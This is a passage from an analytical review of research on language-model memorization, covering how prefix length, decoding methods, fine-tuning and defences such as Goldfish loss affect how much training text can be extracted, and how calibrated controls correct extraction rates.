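Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so text before the gap cut the model's uncertainty by more than half. Perplexity fell gradually with each shift of context from after the gap to before it. A causal language model still writes the missing passage from left to right, and without the words just before the gap it has no reliable basis for predicting the first missing words.

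The text after the gap did contribute to recall. For excerpts repeated 128 times, von Arx and Dieudonné replaced the text on one side of the gap at a time with an unrelated passage of the same length. Recall fell in both cases, but much further when they replaced the text before the gap, even though the model attended substantially to both sides.

The figures in the table are averages over all repetition counts, and they measure how well the model predicted the text, not how often it reproduced it. A perplexity of 28 is far too high for word-for-word copying, and a model that had never seen a book could still rank many of its words in the top 40. The figures are good evidence about which side matters more, but they don't show how much memorized text either side would extract.

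Given a 100-token prefix and no suffix, the left-to-right model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing the next 32 tokens in 3,279 cases, about 1% of those tested. The fill-in-the-middle model reached that level in 2,230 cases, probably because its training cut each copy of an excerpt at different points, so it rarely trained on the same long continuation twice. When excerpts were repeated 128 times, though, the fill-in-the-middle model did better than the left-to-right model on these 32-token targets.

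The study also partly replicated the offset effect. Both models recalled far more from the first 100 tokens of an excerpt than from prefixes at random points within it. The replication is not fully independent, since the researchers work at the same university as Xu and colleagues and thank two of them for guidance.

### Moving sensitive text deeper into the window

If models recall text best from the start of the window, a developer could try to keep sensitive text out of that position. Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with random passages from other books, leaving the rest the same in every copy. They then prompted models trained on the altered excerpts with the first 500 tokens of the unchanged part.

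| Excerpts repeated 128 times | ROUGE-L, 1B | ROUGE-L, 8B | Perplexity, 1B | Perplexity, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text from the start of the window | 0.744 | 0.965 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Repeated text after 4,000 varied tokens | 0.181 | 0.181 | 16.0 | 3.6 |

Recall fell to the level of unrelated text and stayed there when the team doubled the repetitions to 256, lengthened the prefix to 3,000 tokens, or started the prefix up to 2,048 tokens further into the unchanged part. The output was also more varied than the original models' failed recalls, which tended to be repetitive.

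The perplexity figures are a reason for caution. For the 8B model, perplexity on the protected text fell from 82.2 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128, so the model had clearly learned a lot about these passages even though greedy decoding did not reproduce them. A perplexity of 3.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.28 per token, which is much too low to extract an average 50-token passage by repeated sampling. But the model may know some stretches far better than the average. The team tested only greedy decoding, which misses a passage if even one token is not the model's top choice, and they say that their method offers no formal guarantee.

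A more serious gap is that the reported prompts always began with the protected text, whereas in training that text always followed 4,000 tokens of other text. An attacker could recreate the training arrangement by putting 4,000 tokens of unrelated prose before the prefix. In the random-string experiments, recall depended on having some text in front, which suggests that this attack is worth testing before anyone relies on the method.

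The method may also reduce general performance. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 19% higher than for the ordinary models at both sizes (22.31 against 18.71 for the 1B model, and 15.71 against 13.15 for the 8B). However, accuracy on most standard benchmarks was similar, and Xu and colleagues report that general performance did not suffer.

Developers would also have to know in advance which texts are sensitive, and to find every copy. A news story published on hundreds of websites will sometimes appear at the start of a window unless someone detects and moves each copy.

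Goldfish loss avoids this problem because it applies to all of the training text. It leaves a small, fixed selection of tokens out of the training objective, so the model is never trained to predict them and tends to make mistakes when it reaches them. Xu and colleagues left out 2% of tokens and found that ROUGE-L scores stayed below 0.4 at offset 0, where the ordinary 8B model scored above 0.95 on most excerpts after 128 exposures. The 8B model's perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 13.15 to 12.44.

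The 8B and 70B models in Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, were trained with Goldfish loss. *Apertus* (2025) reports ROUGE-L scores of about 0.18, the level of unrelated text, for passages repeated up to 128 times and prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens.

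## How much of the matching text could the model have predicted without memorizing it?

With the usual 50-token suffix, a model could have predicted very little of the matching text without memorizing it. In a test on Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 37 of 5,000 passages from its training data and only one of 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. With 10-token suffixes it reproduced 377 and 91, so the newer passages matched about a quarter as often. Cooper and colleagues report these figures in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, which works out how to correct an extraction rate for predictable text.

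The correction matters because a longer prefix also helps a model predict text it has never seen, as GPT-2's results on the Pile showed. If the extra context raises the probability of each token in an unseen ten-token phrase from 0.8 to 0.9, the chance of an exact match rises from 11% to 35%. Truncated sampling can also raise this chance, because it favours likely tokens whether or not the model memorized them.

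### Copying that looks like extraction

The clearest case is the "repeat after me" prompt mentioned at the start, which had a success rate of 70.1% on training text and 70.6% on unseen text. A researcher who tested only the training passages could have reported a 70% extraction rate.

The shortest-prompt test described earlier can fail in the same way. It searches for the shortest prompt of any kind that produces a target text, and treats a prompt shorter than the target as evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues tried a version of it on Llama 2 13B with a looser success rule, because prompts that the published code marked as successful often failed when the model generated text. They found a 14-token prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line about missing every shot you don't take. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player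 Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The Brunson prompt contained several words of the remark itself.

### How the matched comparison works

Cooper and colleagues compare training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have memorized:

1. Choose the passages to test, and collect unseen passages (the controls) of the same length and format from the same kind of source.
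2. Run both sets through the same procedure, with the same model, prefix length, suffix length and decoding method. Each passage's score is the probability that the model produces its true suffix.
3. Decide what false-positive rate is acceptable, and use the control scores to set a threshold that keeps to it.
4. Count a test passage as memorized only if its score is above the threshold.
5. Subtract the false-positive rate from the share of test passages that pass.

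For a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ and $N$ controls, the threshold is the $K$-th highest control score, where

$$K=\lfloor \alpha(N+1)\rfloor .$$

With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, $K$ is 5. The reasoning is that if a test passage were really unseen text of the same kind, its score would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 5,001 scores. To pass, it would have to land in the top five, which has a probability of 5/5,001, or almost exactly 0.1%. If $G$ is the share of test passages that pass, the calibrated memorization rate is

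$$M=G-\frac{K}{N+1}.$$

This method needs no special rule for the "repeat after me" prompt. The prompt raises the control scores as much as the other scores, so the threshold also rises and the text no longer appears to have been extracted.

With 5,000 controls, the test cannot guarantee a false-positive rate below 1 in 5,001. The 0.1% rate is also an average over all the sets of controls a researcher might have drawn. For any one set, the true rate will usually lie between 0.03% and 0.2%.

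The result also depends on how well the controls match the Enron passages. Hayes and colleagues compared those passages with unseen emails from a 2007 spam-filtering dataset, which may be more or less predictable than mail from an energy company.

### Short and long suffixes on Wikipedia

For the Wikipedia test, Cooper and colleagues took training passages from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, and controls from entries dated 2024. Every prefix was 50 tokens long. The first two rows below are for greedy decoding, and the last two are for top-k sampling with $k=40$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

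| Measure | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a suffix must exceed | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Calibrated memorization rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The calibrated rate is higher for long suffixes than for short ones, whereas the raw greedy rate is ten times higher for short ones. The model can't have memorized 50 tokens of a passage without memorizing the first ten, so the calibrated rate is lower for short suffixes because the test misses more of the memorized ones. The model predicts many unseen ten-token suffixes with near certainty, so a memorized one rarely stands out. It almost never gives an unseen 50-token suffix a high probability, so even a probability of one in 100,000 is unusually high at that length.

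Shorter suffixes are worse still. With a single-token suffix, greedy decoding matched 65% of training passages and 58% of controls.

Even the 0.04% floor is too high, because the one control that the model reproduced turned out to contain text from before the training cutoff. The team searched manually and found 12 such controls among the 5,000. They kept them for the results in the table because a contaminated control can only raise the threshold and make the test stricter. At the strictest false-positive rate, where the single highest control sets the threshold, removing the 12 raised the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06%.

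The team also ran the test with untruncated sampling, using the cleaned controls. The calibrated rate for OLMo 2 32B was again higher for long suffixes, at 3.70% for 50 tokens and 1.18% for 10 tokens. Comparing the 3.70% with the 2.64% for top-k sampling does not show how decoding affects the calibrated rate, because the top-k figure came from the uncleaned controls. In principle, the decoding method should affect the calibrated rate much less than raw extraction, because a method that makes all likely text more likely also raises the threshold.

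### Memorized text that no one could extract

Measuring how much of a single book a model has memorized leaves no population to sample, so Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. They scored every overlapping 50-token suffix in both books of each pair, again with 50-token prefixes and top-k sampling. The highest score in each unseen book, rounded up to the next power of ten, became the threshold for the training book paired with it.

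First they had to remove quotations from the unseen books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model almost certainly trained on.

| Training book | Unseen book | Threshold | Share of the book above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
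| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | one suffix | – |

These shares are much higher than the team's earlier ones. Cooper and colleagues had found about 14% coverage for both *The Hunger Games* and *We Were Eight Years in Power* in the same model, using the 0.1% threshold of their 2025 book study.

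A probability of $10^{-21}$ for a 50-token passage can still be evidence of memorization, because it averages about 0.38 per token. That is high for new prose, where many words could come next. No 50-token stretch of Dan Brown's own prose in *The Secret of Secrets* had a higher probability.

The book results are less certain than the Wikipedia ones. Each threshold is based on one unseen book, and the team can't estimate its false-positive rate. Llama 3.1 70B was also probably trained on many reviews and summaries of *The Da Vinci Code*, and none of *The Secret of Secrets*. The controls can't rule out that plot and character details from those sources made the older book's wording easier to predict, even where the model had not memorized it. Raising the threshold 100,000-fold removes some of these doubtful cases, but it raises the required average probability per token only from 0.38 to 0.48.

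Most of this memorized text would be unlikely to appear in practice. A suffix with a probability of $10^{-21}$ needs about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per suffix, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies word for word, compared with the 68.5% that the model has memorized. Allowing up to five token edits raises the share that qualifies to 18.7%.

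The beam search described earlier, which uses about as much compute as 20 random samples, recovered exact suffixes covering 10.4% of the book. Some of these, covering 1.8% of the book, were too improbable for 100,000 random attempts to produce. The decoding method therefore affects how much text someone can extract with a given amount of compute, but not how much the model has memorized.

### Has anyone calibrated the prefix effect?

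Cooper and colleagues used 50-token prefixes for all the calibrated results above, though they varied the suffix length from 1 to 50 tokens.

The best evidence on longer prefixes comes from the controls in Cooper and colleagues' 2025 book study, which used prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens on text the models had not seen. One control was Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. Across all prefix lengths, it reproduced only the copyright notice, a list of page numbers and three widely copied quotations, from Malcolm X, the Bible and Barack Obama, when tested on *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

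The other control was Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the unseen 2025 novel mentioned earlier. The team could not extract the novel's own text from any of five models. In Llama 3.1 70B, with prefixes of 200 tokens or longer, only one of about 62,000 suffixes had a probability as high as $10^{-16}$.

At the 0.1% threshold, there was almost nothing to subtract at any prefix length, so the kind of predictability these controls measure cannot explain the steep rise in coverage of *Beloved* described earlier. This is strong evidence that longer prefixes help extract memorized text.

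The control does not show how much of the rise comes from memorization, though. Suppose the model has a 0.06% chance of producing a partly memorized suffix, and a longer prefix doubles this to 0.12%, above the 0.1% threshold, by making clear which character is speaking. The same doubling would leave an unseen suffix far below 0.1%, so the control would not detect the effect. Setting a new threshold from unseen text at each prefix length would correct for this, because ordinary help from context would raise the threshold too.

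The thresholds from the four book pairs apply only to 50-token prefixes, so they can't be used for longer ones. The $10^{-16}$ suffix in Henry's novel scored about 100,000 times higher than the strictest of these thresholds. That suffix comes from a different book, but its score suggests that unseen text can score much higher when the model has more context.

Other studies of prefix length do less to rule out text the model could have predicted without memorizing it. The 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 as a baseline, a different and possibly weaker predictor, instead of testing GPT-Neo on passages it had not seen. The October 2026 study by Satvaty and colleagues counted a 32-token suffix as exposed if its probability was at least about one in nine million. That threshold is about 80 times lower than the one needed for OLMo 2 32B on 50-token Wikipedia suffixes, even though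 shorter suffixes generally need a higher threshold. The models and texts differ, but some of the passages that became exposed with longer prefixes may only have become easier to predict.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) compares training and unseen text more directly, using greedy decoding and several prefix lengths. It concludes that once a deduplicated training set is large enough, the model's general ability to predict text explains every successful extraction. But deduplication removes the repeated passages that models memorize best, so the result may not hold for a novel or a licence that appears many times in the training data.

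### Completing text that was removed from training

Models can also complete passages that were deleted from their training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They found 151,598 passages for which it could produce the next 25 tokens from the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and retrained from scratch. Across the model sizes they tested, the new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages.

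*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B and 1,000 memorized sequences, some of them boilerplate. After the researchers removed the exact copies, the model could still complete more than 60% of the sequences.

Near-copies left in the training data seem to explain most of the surviving completions. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the passages that the new model still completed and found a near-copy of each one in the training data. When they used a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch sharing five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the share still completed fell to about 1%. Most of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had independently composed a distinctive passage that matched the deleted one.

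They then showed that someone could exploit the gap. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. One method replaced tokens at random positions, and another changed the case of letters. The altered copies shared no long run of tokens with the original, yet models fine-tuned on them could often reproduce it. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded when half the tokens in each copy were random. Cutting the text into short pieces worked much less well.

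This is also a warning about Goldfish loss, a training method that leaves out a fixed selection of tokens to stop a model from memorizing a passage. If the training data contains slightly different versions of the passage, the method may leave out different tokens in each, and the model can learn from one version what was left out of another.

Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy of a training passage counts as training data for this purpose. If a developer deletes one exact wording of a famous quotation and the model still completes it, the model has memorized the quotation from the other versions. They make the same objection to *How much do language models memorize?*, arguing that the text it treats as unseen may include near-copies of training text. They also point out that a failed test under one procedure doesn't invalidate a calibrated result under another.

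The reply is convincing about what the deletion experiments mean for memorization, but it overstates the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. They report that successful completion and presence in the training data largely coincide, and they mainly criticize defining training data by exact overlap, a criticism both teams share. A developer who deletes only the exact copies of a text can't assume the model won't be able to reproduce it, and a researcher choosing controls has to look for near-copies too.

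## Does the effect of decoding survive fine-tuning on a new body of text?

The effect of decoding sometimes survives fine-tuning. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on three specialized collections of text, top-k and top-p sampling greatly increased reuse of the new text in one model and reduced it in another. The third model reused too little of its new text to show any effect. All three kept GPT-2's original objective of predicting the next token, so only the training text changed. Most later studies of fine-tuned models used a single decoding setting, so they provide better evidence about prefix length than about decoding.

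### Three versions of GPT-2 small

Lee and colleagues trained three separate copies of the smallest GPT-2, each on one collection:

- 277,947 patent claims;
- 200,000 scientific articles related to COVID-19, each cut to the first five paragraphs from its introduction onwards;
- 250,000 abstracts from arXiv, a website for scientific papers, dating from 1993 to 2019.

The researchers held back a fifth of each collection for testing, and stopped training if the error on this unseen text rose too far above the error on the training text. Training took 30,000 to 44,000 steps with one sample per step, so the models probably made at most about one pass through their collections.

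The team then generated 10,000 texts from each model with each sampling method, using the same empty prompt and settings as for the original GPT-2. They ran their detector on these texts, first against the new collection and then against OpenWebText, the reconstruction of GPT-2's original training data. They did not test greedy decoding or prompt the models with prefixes from the training text.

### Reuse of the new text

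The counts below are numbers of texts out of 10,000 that reuse the model's fine-tuning data.

| Model | Kind of reuse | Untruncated | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Verbatim | 43 | 46 | 72 |
| COVID-19 | Paraphrase | 90 | 548 | 388 |
| COVID-19 | Idea | 42 | 485 | 228 |
| Patents | Verbatim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patents | Paraphrase | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Patents | Idea | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| arXiv | Verbatim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
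| arXiv | Paraphrase | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| arXiv | Idea | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the COVID-19 model, top-k sampling produced six times as many paraphrases as untruncated sampling, and top-p produced four times as many. In the original GPT-2, both methods only doubled the count. Exact copying changed much less. The difference between 43 and 46 exact copies is negligible. A split as uneven as 43 to 72 would arise by chance about 1% of the time, by the coin-toss test used earlier.

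Most of the verbatim cases that Lee and colleagues inspected were passages repeated throughout the collection. Part of a copyright statement from the medical publisher BMJ, for example, appeared 588 times. The model may have memorized these passages too strongly for top-k to make much difference.

The paraphrase counts are harder to interpret. In one example, the model wrote that cardiovascular disease, diabetes and hypertension increase the risk of severe COVID-19. The detector matched this to an article that lists the same conditions along with obesity. Many articles on the disease say something similar, so truncated sampling could increase the matches even if the model had memorized no particular article. A separate comparison with the articles held back from training would have helped measure this, but Lee and colleagues do not report one.

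The reversal in the patent model is also unlikely to be chance. If the methods were equally likely to produce a paraphrase, a split as uneven as 32 to 3 would occur less than once in a million trials. Even the higher count, though, is only 0.32% of the texts. Lee and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Truncation may have removed unusual technical terms that the reused passages needed, but nobody has tested this.

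The usual sign of overfitting, a higher error on unseen text than on training text, would not have identified the model that copied most. At the end of training, the error on unseen text was 14% higher in the arXiv model and 13% higher in the patent model, but only 3% higher in the COVID-19 model.

### Reuse of GPT-2's original training data

Fine-tuning almost eliminated exact copying from OpenWebText. The original model had produced 182 such texts across the three sampling methods, while the three fine-tuned models together produced two. The other kinds of reuse became more common in two of the models:

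| Model | Kind of reuse | Untruncated | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | Paraphrase | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Original GPT-2 | Idea | 5 | 38 | 15 |
| Patents | Paraphrase | 36 | 171 | 94 |
| Patents | Idea | 21 | 161 | 130 |
| COVID-19 | Paraphrase | 6 | 79 | 57 |
| COVID-19 | Idea | 6 | 122 | 79 |

The arXiv model reused OpenWebText in only three cases. In the COVID-19 model, paraphrase rose under top-k and top-p sampling but fell from 16 texts to 6 under untruncated sampling.

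Surprisingly, the model trained on patents overlaps more with web pages than with patents. Part of the reason may be that OpenWebText has about eight million documents, nearly 30 times as many as the patent collection, which gives more chances for a loose match. Some web pages also quote patents. The detector matched one patent claim the model generated to a page that reproduces a claim by Apple, and another to a stock phrase about a memory that stores instructions for a processor. Someone drafting a patent could write either passage without having seen those pages.

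Running newly filed patents through the same detector would show how much overlap to expect from patent style alone. Without that comparison, the increase is weak evidence that fine-tuning makes a model reuse more of its older training data. It is better evidence that truncated sampling produces more text that the detector flags.

### Removing similar documents

Lee and colleagues propose two reasons for the differences between the models. A model may reuse more of its original training data when the new collection resembles it, and more of the new collection when the documents in that collection resemble each other.

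To test the first idea, they measured how well the original GPT-2 predicted each collection, treating low perplexity as a sign of similarity to OpenWebText. Patents had the lowest perplexity, followed by the COVID-19 articles and the arXiv abstracts. The models' reuse of OpenWebText followed the same order. With only three collections, however, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six.

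The team therefore trained new pairs of patent and COVID-19 models. One model in each pair trained on a collection without the 30% of documents that had the lowest perplexity. The other trained on the same number of documents, selected without regard to perplexity.

The second experiment concerned repetition within the COVID-19 collection, whose articles were on average more than twice as similar to one another as the documents in the other two collections. The team removed 11,120 highly similar articles, about 6% of the total, and compared a model trained on the remaining articles with one trained on a random selection of the same size.

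The table gives the number of texts with any kind of reuse, out of 5,000, without and with the filter.

| Model and source of the reused text | Untruncated | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, reusing OpenWebText | 37 → 20 | 218 → 133 | 125 → 86 |
| COVID-19, reusing OpenWebText | 13 → 5 | 173 → 92 | 118 → 60 |
| COVID-19, reusing COVID-19 articles | 101 → 84 | 550 → 398 | 322 → 258 |

Reuse fell in all nine comparisons, and the paper reports every decline as statistically significant except the two COVID-19 results for untruncated sampling. (For the fall from 37 to 20, the paper gives a p-value of 0.002, but the p-value calculated from the counts is about 0.02, still below the usual 0.05 threshold.) Removing 6% of the COVID-19 articles reduced reuse under top-k sampling by 28%, so the similar articles had a disproportionate effect. The evidence is weaker for exact copying, which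 fell from 47 texts to 32 across the three methods and did not change under top-k.

These experiments also repeat the comparison of sampling methods in six newly trained models. In all six, top-k produced the most reuse and untruncated sampling the least, so the result for the COVID-19 model was not specific to one training run. The team did not retest the patent model's reuse of patents, where the order had reversed.

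The filtering results support removing near-duplicates before fine-tuning. They provide weaker support for the idea that corpus similarity explains why the three original models differed. Text can have low perplexity because it is formulaic, as patent claims are, and not only because it resembles web text. The collections also differ in subject, style and document length. Each filtered model came from a single training run, and the significance tests account only for chance in the generated texts, not for differences between runs. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned only the smallest GPT-2 because of limited computing resources, and they caution that other language models may behave differently.

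### More repetition, and fewer trainable parameters

A later experiment suggests that scientific writing is not inherently hard to memorize. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on arXiv papers from 2023 and applied Lee and colleagues' detector. They trained for ten epochs (complete passes through the data) with up to 20 copies of each sample, so the same text could appear 200 times during training. With 20 copies and all parameters trainable, more than half of GPT-2 small's 1,000 outputs contained paraphrased training text. Lee and colleagues' arXiv model, trained with far less repetition, had produced almost no such outputs.

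Wang and Li used the same decoding settings throughout (top-k of 50, top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.8) and started every text from a single special token. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of repetition, but not of sampling method or prefix length.

They also tested fine-tuning methods that need less compute. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Head-only tuning, as they call it, updates the output layer and the last two of the model's main layers. Both produced almost no detectable reuse, even with 20 copies of each sample.

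This seems to contradict *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022), in which Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues found that tuning only the head, or output layer, carried the greatest risk. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the Penn Treebank and Enron emails, updating all the parameters, only the head, or adapters, which are small modules added inside the model. The conference version is titled *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models*.

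Their first test measured how well someone could tell which texts the model had trained on. It compared each text's probability before and after fine-tuning, using a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 10% of unseen texts. On Wikipedia, it identified 81.6% of the training texts after head-only tuning, 19.2% after full tuning, and 15% to 17% with adapters.

For the second test, they added 50 copies of the sentence "the secret number is 940955" to the training data and measured the number's exposure, a score based on how highly the model ranked it among all six-digit possibilities. A score of about 20 would mean that it ranked first. Scores ranged from 10.8 to 12.0 for head-only tuning and from 1.3 to 7.0 for full tuning. The smaller adapters scored lowest, but the larger ones scored higher than head-only tuning on two of the three datasets, so the results do not show that adapters are safer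 in general.

The two studies can disagree because they measured different things. Mireshghallah and colleagues generated no text, so they tested neither decoding methods nor prefix lengths. Fine-tuning can make a training text noticeably more probable but still unlikely to be generated from an empty prompt. For instance, a score of 12 puts the secret number about 244th out of a million, so greedy decoding would almost certainly miss it. The studies' versions of head-only tuning also changed different parts of the model.

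### Temperature in larger models

LoRA looks less protective when the prompt includes part of the training text. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a thesis posted online in 2025, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 short passages about the side effects of medicines. Savine repeated one sentence in the training data, prompted the model with its first half, and generated the rest at three temperatures:

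| Copies in the training data | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | whole suffix | 20% of the suffix | 20% of the suffix |
| 32 | whole suffix | whole suffix | whole suffix |

The percentages measure the longest unbroken match. These results agree with the earlier calculation, in which decoding matters most for passages that the model has partly memorized. But they come from one sentence, with one printed output for each setting, so they illustrate the pattern but do not prove it. Savine always split sequences at the midpoint and did not test the effect of prefix length.

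The thesis is mainly about which of the model's matrices LoRA should modify. In a test similar to the first one by Mireshghallah and colleagues, training text was easier to identify when LoRA modified the attention mechanism's value and output matrices than when it modified the query and key matrices.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, studied models further pre-trained on medical text. They report that memorization increased with input length, which they varied from 50 to 500 tokens, while temperature had "limited influence". With 50-token inputs from a collection of clinical guidelines, 10.5% of outputs from the medical model Meditron 7B contained a matching run of at least 30 tokens, compared with 1.2% for Llama 2 7B, the model Meditron was built from.

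The measure Li and colleagues used may partly explain why temperature mattered so little. It accepts a 30-token match anywhere in an output of up to 500 tokens, so one unusual token doesn't rule out a match as it would in the standard test. Much of the copied text was also boilerplate. Li and colleagues manually examined 400 passages copied from the guidelines, and 192 were the same disclaimer from the medical website WikiDoc.

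### Longer prefixes after fine-tuning

The evidence that longer prefixes still help after fine-tuning is stronger. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) fine-tuned StarCoder2, a family of code models, on 20,000 Java files. They used greedy decoding throughout and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly after prefixes of 100 to 250 tokens. They ran the same test before fine-tuning, which gives an estimate of how much of the new code was predictable without memorization.

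The table covers passages that occurred more than three times in the new data. The figures for the original models are the final rates minus the published increases.

| Model | Prefix | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 100 tokens | 26% | 63% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 250 tokens | 31% | 82% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 100 tokens | 30% | 61% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 250 tokens | 41% | 89% |

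Longer prefixes also raised the extraction rate for the original models, but by much less. In the 3B model, the extra 150 tokens raised the rate by about 5 percentage points before fine-tuning and 18 points afterwards. Better prediction of unfamiliar code therefore cannot easily explain the whole effect of longer prefixes. The comparison is imperfect because the original models may already have memorized common licences, even though the new files had been screened for near-duplicates of their training data. The high rates also depend on repetition. With 100-token prefixes, the fine-tuned models completed fewer than 8% of the passages that occurred only once.

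In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) tested shorter prefixes of 12, 16 and 20 tokens, again using only greedy decoding. The models memorized many training passages before reaching their best performance on unseen text. Mireshghallah and colleagues similarly found that memorization kept rising after performance on unseen text levelled off. Stopping training when performance on unseen text no longer improves therefore does not prevent memorization.

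Salerno and colleagues also tested how much of the original training code remained extractable after fine-tuning. With greedy decoding, the extraction rate for the 15B model fell from 45.5% to 15.5% with 100-token prefixes, and from 54.9% to 23.5% with 250-token prefixes. Repeated sampling might still recover some of the missing passages. Lee and colleagues' use of empty prompts may therefore partly explain why their fine-tuned models copied almost nothing exactly from OpenWebText.

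## Do both effects survive fine-tuning for a particular task?

Both effects survive in some tasks, according to the one study that tested them together. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's T5 for five tasks. In the summarization and medical dialogue models, greedy decoding reproduced more training text than random sampling, and longer prefixes extracted more than shorter ones. The models for sentiment classification and question answering reproduced very little under any setting. The evidence is stronger for decoding than for prefix length, because the untuned T5 already matched much of the same text.

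Zeng and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues together with Lee and colleagues for the claim that sampling method and prefix length both affect memorization. Each of those teams established only one of the two effects.

### Training on inputs and outputs

The fine-tuned models in the previous section mostly learned to predict every token of a new collection of text. Fine-tuning for a task instead uses pairs of an input, such as a news article, and a target output, such as its summary. T5 has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. Fine-tuning penalizes errors only in the output, so the summarization model was not trained to generate the articles.

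Zeng and colleagues looked for text from the inputs anyway. Inputs usually contain more information than outputs, and they may be private, as when a patient describes symptoms to a doctor. The team fine-tuned T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, separately on five collections:

- Multi-News, with about 45,000 sets of news articles to summarize;
- HealthCareMagic, with 112,000 questions from patients for the model to answer as a doctor;
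- IMDB, with 25,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative;
- SQuAD v2, with 130,000 questions about Wikipedia passages;
- WMT16, with about 451,000 English sentences to translate into German.

They then took 10,000 inputs from each collection and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, without the instruction to summarize, classify or translate. (For translation they used 15 tokens, because the sentences are short.) A search engine picked the ten suffixes most similar to each output, and the team checked these for matches using the same alignment program as Lee and colleagues. An output counted even if it matched the suffix of a different input. The team also ran the same prefixes through the untuned T5.

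Zeng and colleagues used much looser criteria than the GPT-2 study. They required a match of only 50 characters, compared with at least 150, and also counted paraphrases that failed the extra checks, labelling them low-confidence.

### Greedy decoding against three kinds of sampling

The table gives the share of outputs from 50-token prefixes that matched training inputs in any way. Top-k sampling used $k=40$, top-p used $p=0.8$, and what the team calls "temperature" is untruncated sampling.

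| Task | Greedy | Top-p | Top-k | Untruncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 22.33% | 13.57% | 10.80% | 5.82% |
| Medical dialogue | 8.27% | 7.26% | 5.76% | 3.72% |
| Sentiment classification | 0.80% | 1.08% | 1.02% | 0.89% |
| Question answering | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

In the first two tasks, the methods rank in the order that the separate studies of pre-trained models had suggested. In summarization, the team's confidence intervals for the four methods do not overlap. In dialogue, the intervals for greedy decoding (7.75% to 8.79%) and top-p (6.78% to 7.77%) overlap slightly.

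Greedy decoding and top-p sampling produced exact copies at almost the same rate. In summarization, 4.23% of greedy outputs and 4.07% of top-p outputs contained a verbatim match, compared with 2.54% for top-k and 1.28% for untruncated sampling. The gap between their totals comes from paraphrases, which appeared in 17.45% of greedy outputs and 8.96% of top-p outputs. The similar verbatim rates fit the earlier calculation, in which top-p at 0.8 reproduced a well-memorized passage as reliably as greedy decoding.

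Only 0.02% of the dialogue model's greedy outputs contained any exact copying. Nearly all of its matches were paraphrases or condensed versions of what patients had written, so the result provides little evidence about word-for-word extraction.

Zeng and colleagues report that sampling had a negligible effect on memorization in the sentiment model, or even increased it. The confidence intervals for all four methods overlap. By the coin-toss test used earlier, a gap as large as the one between top-p and greedy decoding (108 outputs against 80) would arise by chance about 5% of the time. For top-k the probability is 12%, and for untruncated sampling it is 54%. With three comparisons, these results are too weak to show that sampling increases memorization in low-memorization tasks.

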